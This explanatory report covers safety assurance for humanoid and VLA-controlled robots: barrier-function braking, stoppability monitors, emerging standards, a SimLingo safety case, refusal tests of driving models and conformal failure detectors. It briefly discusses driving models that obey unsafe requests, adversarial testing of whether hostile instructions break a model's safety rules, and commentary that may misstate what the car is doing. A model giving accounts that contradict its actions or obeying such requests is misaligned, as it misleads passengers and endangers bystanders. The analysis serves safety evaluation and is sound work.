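Suppose a robot is moving towards a barrier at speed v and can brake at up to 2 m/s². It needs v²/4 metres to stop, so its margin at distance d is h = d − v²/4. If it brakes at rate b, the margin changes at a rate of −v + vb/2. With α = 1 per second, the rule becomes b ≥ 2(1 − h/v). At a speed of 1 metre a second, this gives:

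| Distance to the barrier | Margin h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 1.00 m | none |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | 1 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |

The guarantee holds only if the real robot brakes as the equation assumes. If its feet slip and it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 0.5 metres to stop. From the last position in the table, which the filter still accepts as safe, it would hit the barrier at 0.7 m/s.

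Engineers can measure how a wheeled robot brakes and add a margin for error. This is much harder for a legged robot, because its available braking depends on which foot is on the ground and how far it is through a step. The filter may also act only on the speed command to a learned walking policy, and nobody has an exact equation for how that policy will respond. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that model errors, imperfect tracking of commands and outside pushes can weaken a guarantee based on planned movements alone.

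One remedy is to require a safety margin larger than the model's greatest possible error. *Learning to Nudge* (2026), on robots moving among loose objects, shows that the guarantee then holds for the real system. But someone must first establish that maximum, and a few hundred trials of a walking robot may not include it. *SHIELD* (2025) instead learns from data how a G1's walking differs from a simple model. Its filter outperformed an ordinary one on the real robot, but it guarantees safety only with some probability.

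A filter that keeps the robot away from people can also conflict with balance, if the braking it requires would tip the robot over. Designers have to decide which limit takes priority when no command satisfies both. *CBF-RL* applies the filter during training so that the policy learns to stay within the limit on its own. If developers then remove the filter, nothing enforces the limit in operation.

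### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

A humanoid robot can get into positions from which it cannot stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise such positions early enough to stop the robot before it reaches them.

They used a fixed fallback controller that brings a G1 to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. They then took states from a pick-and-place task, ran the fallback from each one in a simulator, and recorded whether the robot reached the stance without falling or hitting anything. The network learned from these outcomes to estimate the probability of a safe stop. In each round of training, the team collected more examples from the parts of the task where the previous version of the network had made mistakes.

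| Test | Training examples | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, targeted examples | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, evenly spaced examples | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, evenly spaced examples | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot, targeted examples | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |

Choosing examples this way clearly saves data, but the monitor is less dependable when the floor changes. When the floor had more grip than in training, the monitor's recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent, because the robot's feet no longer slid slightly, which made it trip.

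Most of the unsafe states involved the robot's arms hitting something rather than the robot losing its balance. The robot was usually standing still, and the fallback controller moved its arms to their set position without accounting for the surroundings. These states occurred mostly in the picking and placing phases. If the robot stopped before every one, it could hardly do its job, so a fallback that moves the arms more carefully might help more than a better monitor.

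Sun and colleagues raised recognition of unsafe states to 99.4 per cent by making the monitor more cautious, but it then rejected 38 per cent of safe states. They argue that more than 99 per cent satisfies the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2. IEC 61508 accepts a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 at SIL 2 only for functions needed no more than once a year, whereas this robot enters unsafe states every time it does its task. If it did so ten times an hour and the monitor missed 0.6 per cent of them, the monitor would miss one about every 16 hours. For a function used this often, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

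The percentage also counts individual states, and neighbouring states are nearly identical, so the monitor could miss an entire unsafe phase. Even a much better percentage would not cover hardware faults, software errors or floors that the simulator left out. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself support a certifiable PFHD. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the monitor.

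When a stop is no longer possible, the robot can still fall less dangerously. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) combines two estimates of whether a stop will succeed. Unless both are favourable, the robot switches to a damping mode, in which its joints resist movement as it falls. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a robot to fall in a way that limits damage to its own parts, which does not necessarily protect bystanders. A robot 1.3 metres tall can hit someone more than a metre away by toppling over. Until someone can reliably quantify the risk of a fall, the best protection is to keep people out of that range with fences and distance.

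### Standards for humanoids

ISO still lists the international standard for these robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves homes to other standards. A later part will cover complete applications, such as the Siemens cell.

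Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That suggests publication in mid-2028, after the EU's Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European version.

China has moved faster, but its first standards mainly concern performance. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that six national standards will take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation testing. The motion-control standard is recommended, not mandatory, according to JRJ's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026).

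In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a lead drafter explains some of the numbers. The robot should update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 ms. Near people, the recommended top speed is 0.5 metres a second. The speed limit directly reduces the separation distance needed and the force of a collision. The update rates are easy to test, but a robot can meet them and still fall whenever it has to stop in the middle of a step.

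On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards and invited comments until 9 December (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). At least three of them are for humanoids, covering electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design (Zhou and Zhang, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The ethics standard would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots and to get consent before intimate physical contact. For a robot like the G1, the mechanical standard would be more useful if it set a maximum stopping distance and required tests that trigger the stop at every point in a step.

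## Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

The humanoid in the Siemens cell carried one kind of cube between two fixed workstations, so its engineers knew in advance where it would walk and what it would hold. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements, so the user chooses the task after the safety assessment is finished.

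### From an instruction to a movement

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops a family of such models called Gemini Robotics. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of asking a humanoid to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. A typical VLA would do this in a loop:

1. The software cuts each camera image into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction.
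2. A large neural network processes the patches and words together. Its earlier training on pictures and text lets it connect "watering can" with the right part of the image.
3. The network outputs the next short stretch of movement, for example as target angles for the joints.
4. The robot makes that movement, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

Developers teach the third step mostly with recorded demonstrations. For long tasks, Gemini Robotics adds an embodied reasoning model that divides each task into steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks progress.

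Nobody can list in advance every task that a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model might be given. If its instructions can use 20 verbs, 200 objects and 50 places, there are 200,000 combinations, without counting different wordings or what else is in the room. Most of these are harmless or meaningless, but a few are dangerous, such as "put the bleach next to the baby's bottle". The operational design domain (ODD) can still specify the building, the floor and the heaviest load, but it can't specify the allowed instructions unless the developer gives up much of what makes a VLA useful.

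### A safety case for SimLingo

Driving is an easier place to start because a car can do only a few things. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. SimLingo also follows instructions and comments on its driving.

They began with the hazard analysis and risk assessment that carmakers already use, which combines each possible malfunction with each driving situation and rates how severe, likely and controllable the result is. Their list of functions includes processing camera images, commenting on the driving and rejecting dangerous instructions. Their nine situations are mostly manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For example, if the car fails to reject a passenger's dangerous instruction while reversing, it could back into a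 pedestrian.

Organising the analysis by manoeuvre avoids part of the problem of open-ended language. A passenger can ask the car to reverse in countless ways, but they all lead to the same manoeuvre, and analysts can work out when it is dangerous.

Yu and colleagues also added "safe events", in which the car should follow the instruction. A safety case that covered only refusals would favour a car that ignored every instruction, so they wrote two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones. The same instruction can be dangerous or suitable, depending on the traffic.

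Part of the argument could look like this:

- Claim: SimLingo is sufficiently safe.
  - Context: it drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, and other road users behave randomly.
  - Sub-claim: it processes the camera images properly.
  - Sub-claim: it rejects dangerous instructions, at intersections, when changing lanes, when reversing and so on.
  - Sub-claim: it accepts safe instructions in the same situations.

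The claim about images is familiar from SMIRK, the emergency-braking system whose developers followed AMLAS. The two claims about instructions are new and need new evidence. Yu and colleagues' method is to search the system's existing documents for evidence. That is reasonable for demonstrating a template, but somebody else has to test whether the car really refuses.

*Language2Drive* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Seven driving systems received six unsafe requests, including to park in an occupied bay, follow less than a second behind another car, and drive at least 14 metres a second despite the speed limit.

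| System | Behaved safely | Did the prohibited thing |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Senna | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| OneVL | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

SimLingo obeyed none of the six unsafe requests, but it did not behave safely in any of the six cases either. An assessor who looked only at the last column would have counted six successful refusals. Six cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of unsafe requests, obeying none of them would be consistent with an obedience rate of up to 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test had no matching harmless requests, so it provides no evidence for the sub-claim about accepting safe instructions.

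SimLingo's commentary raises a different problem, because a VLA can generate a sentence and a movement from the same images without the two agreeing. The car might output the words "slowing down for the pedestrian" and keep its speed. Yu and colleagues point out that explanations make passengers feel safer, which is a drawback if the explanation is wrong. Their analysis includes commentary and the alignment of actions among SimLingo's functions, but it works out only the arguments about instructions in detail. *Language2Drive* measured only how the vehicles moved, so it can't show whether a car's commentary matches its movement.

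Engineers could easily collect the missing evidence in a simulator. They could record the commentary and the speed in the same runs and count how often the two disagree. To test whether the commentary influences the driving, they could replace the generated sentence with a different one and check whether the car's path changes. If it doesn't, the commentary shouldn't count as evidence of why the car did anything.

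Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, conflicting inputs and the handling of uncertainty to later work. Their safety case also applies only to the simulator, so it can't support a claim about a real car.

### Gemini Robotics and common sense about harm

A robot with hands has no equivalent of the nine driving situations. Handing someone a cup is the same movement whether the cup holds water or bleach, so analysts can't judge the danger from the movement alone. DeepMind's main approach is to test whether models can identify what could hurt people.

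Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) present the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. They started from injury reports that about 100 US hospitals send to a national database, and rebalanced them so that common accidents did not crowd out rare ones. One AI model turned the reports into short scenarios, another criticised the drafts, and image and video generators illustrated some of the scenarios. Human raters supplied the correct answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to choose the most likely injury from a list, rate its severity, and predict whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk.

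The scores below are for general-purpose models from September 2025, not for Gemini Robotics.

| Part of the benchmark | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Pick the likeliest injury from four | 92.3% correct, average of the three leading models |
| | Recognise whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| | Judge the effect of an action | 74% correct for the top models |
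| 287 videos of 5 to 10 seconds | Find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury | Average error of 0.75 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 164 images with a stated limit of the robot | Point only to objects that respect the limit | Violations in 38.6% of cases for the best model |

The models did worst on the part closest to a robot's work. In a typical case, the robot could lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model had to judge from a picture which objects were light enough. Jindal and colleagues then trained models to reason about such limits before answering, and these did better than all the general-purpose models. Smaller models, which can run quickly on the robot itself, generally did worse than large ones.

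The video result is hard to interpret as a safety margin because the average error of 0.75 seconds combines interventions that come too early, which are merely inconvenient, with ones that come too late. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in 0.75 seconds.

High scores on this benchmark would be encouraging but would leave much uncertain. The benchmark provides a list of four injuries to choose from, whereas a robot tidying a kitchen has to notice the pill while doing something else. Jindal and colleagues also removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed, and videos for which the raters' intervention times varied too much. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes the ambiguous situations that a robot is probably most likely to misjudge. Even a perfect score on 319 scenarios would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 1 per cent on similar ones.

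DeepMind has since begun testing models' decisions as well as their knowledge. Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when uncertain. DeepMind also tests whether hostile instructions can make a model break its safety rules.

The reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can also stop the robot when someone comes too close. According to Parada, it is Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far on benchmarks of human proximity and following safety limits. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the human-detection feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory could not use the feature in place of a laser scanner that must meet PL d.

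### What a success rate establishes

Parada announced the next version of the VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). DeepMind, Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik tested it on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids succeeded 96 per cent of the time at grasping loose metal brackets, sorting them and putting them into designated containers.

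DeepMind did not publish the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of trials makes a large difference:

| Successes | Trials | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 80 to 99.9% |
| 96 | 100 | 90 to 99% |
| 960 | 1,000 | 95 to 97% |

The definition of a trial also matters. If 96 per cent is the success rate for a single bracket and a container needs ten, the robot would fill only about two-thirds of containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ = 0.66), assuming mistakes are independent.

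Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, published success counts for a comparable test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. These models are not VLAs, and Anthropic found in its robotics tests that such models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. The result therefore reflects the combined performance of the model and its control software.

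If the 100 episodes were independent, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39/100) = 0.096, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 51 to 71 per cent. But the robot attempted ten tasks ten times each, and episodes of the same task tend to have the same outcome. For example, a robot that can't grip a certain handle will fail every time it has to use that handle.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of samples:

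n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of episodes, m is the number per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a task. With ρ = 0.5, the 100 episodes are worth only about 18, and the interval widens to roughly 39 to 83 per cent. In the extreme case, the robot always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others. The test then amounts to ten samples, and six successes in ten would give an interval of 26 to 88 per cent. More episodes of the same ten tasks would hardly help. The wider intervals also assume that somebody drew the tasks at random from everything the robot might be asked to do, which nobody can do when the tasks can't be listed.

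Published results suggest that VLAs' success rates vary widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that robots using Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75 per cent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. For the previous version, Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 92 per cent for unscrewing a light bulb and 36 per cent for screwing one in. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first, although both tasks use the same hand and bulb. Similarly, the Mercedes-Benz figure does not show how well the robot would do any other job in the factory.

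None of these figures measures safety. A humanoid may fill every container correctly while swinging its elbow past a worker's head each time, and some failures, such as dropping a bracket into the wrong container, endanger no one. To estimate risk, engineers would have to record contacts, near misses and excessive force separately, whether or not the task succeeded. They would also need far more episodes. A hundred episodes without a dangerous event show only that such events occur in fewer than about 3 per cent of them, which is far too weak to support PL d.

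### Detecting failures with conformal prediction

If a VLA fails in 4 per cent of runs, a detector that picks up trouble early could stop the robot or call a person. It might calculate a score from how much the proposed movements vary when the model runs several times on the same image, or from how unusual the network's internal values are. A high score suggests that something is going wrong, and the designer has to choose the threshold for responding.

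Conformal prediction, which Thumm and colleagues used to predict where a worker's body would be, provides a threshold with a known false-alarm rate:

1. The developers record 100 successful runs that played no part in training the model or the detector.
2. They note the highest score in each run and sort the 100 results from smallest to largest.
3. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, they calculate (100 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.95 and round up to 96. The threshold is the 96th smallest score.
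4. In use, the robot stops as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 100 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. Five of those places are above the 96th score, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/101, or 4.95 per cent. With the 95th score as the threshold, it could be 6/101, which is over the limit. This reasoning depends only on ranking, so it holds whatever the distribution of the scores and however complex the network is. It is also important to use each run's highest score, because a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at every time step would interrupt almost every run.

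That probability is an average over all the sets of 100 calibration runs the developers might have collected. For any one set, the actual false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.9 per cent. More runs would narrow this range.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that output random numbers would satisfy it, yet catch only about 5 per cent of failures. Developers have to measure missed failures in a separate test, which needs real failures. Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 1,000 runs, and its detector catches 80 per cent of those failures and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of the other 960 runs. It catches 32 failures, misses eight, and interrupts 48 runs that would have succeeded, so 60 per cent of its alarms are false. Workers who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the detector off.

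Even the guarantee on false alarms no longer holds once conditions differ from those used for calibration. New lighting might raise the scores of good runs, so that the robot keeps stopping. More dangerously, the score can stay low when the model is confidently wrong about an object it has never seen. For a VLA, every new instruction is a possible shift, so calibrating on ten tasks gives no guarantee for an eleventh. Recalibrating for each new instruction would defeat the purpose of a model meant to follow new instructions without extra preparation.

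The stop monitor that Sun and colleagues built for a G1 rejected many safe states on the real robot. In simulation, it missed more unsafe states when the floor had more grip than in training.

A correct alarm can also come too late. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the reasoning model locates key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for moving on to the next step, but a full cup overflows in less time. The detector also misses harm in a run that looks successful. If the robot passed a knife blade first in some of the 100 calibration runs, that behaviour falls within the threshold for normal.

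### Can the model stay outside the safety argument?

The conventional approach is to give the VLA no safety function. A laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes near, limits on speed and force apply whatever the model outputs, and a fence keeps visitors out. Assessors can evaluate these parts with established methods, and, as in runtime assurance, developers can retrain the model without redoing most of the safety argument. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, safeguards like these would address nearly all the ways a humanoid sorting brackets could injure someone, but not the risk of it falling on them.

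But this layer checks only distance, speed, force and position. A robot in a care home could hand someone the wrong medicine slowly, gently and in the right place. The scanner would have to let the robot come close, because the robot's job is to hand things to people. The harm depends on what the tablets are and who is about to take them. Jindal and colleagues give the similar example of a robot handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. People who want to assure the model itself argue that only something that understands the situation can recognise such harms, and that these harms will become more common as robots move from factories into homes.

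They are right about the gap, but the evidence for the model is still far from filling it. The leading models in September 2025 misjudged the effect of an action in about a quarter of written scenarios. Newer models will have improved on that, but a safety case would need the error rate on the robot's own tasks, and nobody knows how often each task will occur. Adding a second model as a checker helps less than it seems to, because it and the VLA may misread the same label if they learned from much of the same data.

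Engineers can often reduce the problem by turning a harm that depends on meaning into a condition that a simple device can check. An overloaded arm is the easiest case, because a force sensor in the wrist can measure the weight that a model has to estimate from an image. For medicine, a barcode reader can check the box against the prescription, and a scan of the patient's wristband can confirm who is receiving it. Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries a day and the VLA picks up the wrong box once in 1,000 deliveries, or once every 50 days. If the barcode check independently misses one in 1,000 of those errors, a wrong box gets through about once in 137 years. This calculation leaves out errors in the prescription record, which the barcode check would not catch.

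Each of these checks covers only a harm that somebody thought of, and some harms have no simple check. A thermometer can detect hot coffee, but the robot still needs a learned component to recognise a child. In such cases the safety argument has to include the model, and developers should limit the model to tasks where a mistake would do little damage. Benchmark scores and a few hundred trials could be enough evidence to let a robot fetch a blanket, but not to let it choose someone's tablets. If the barcode reader is broken, the robot should leave the box where it is and call a nurse.
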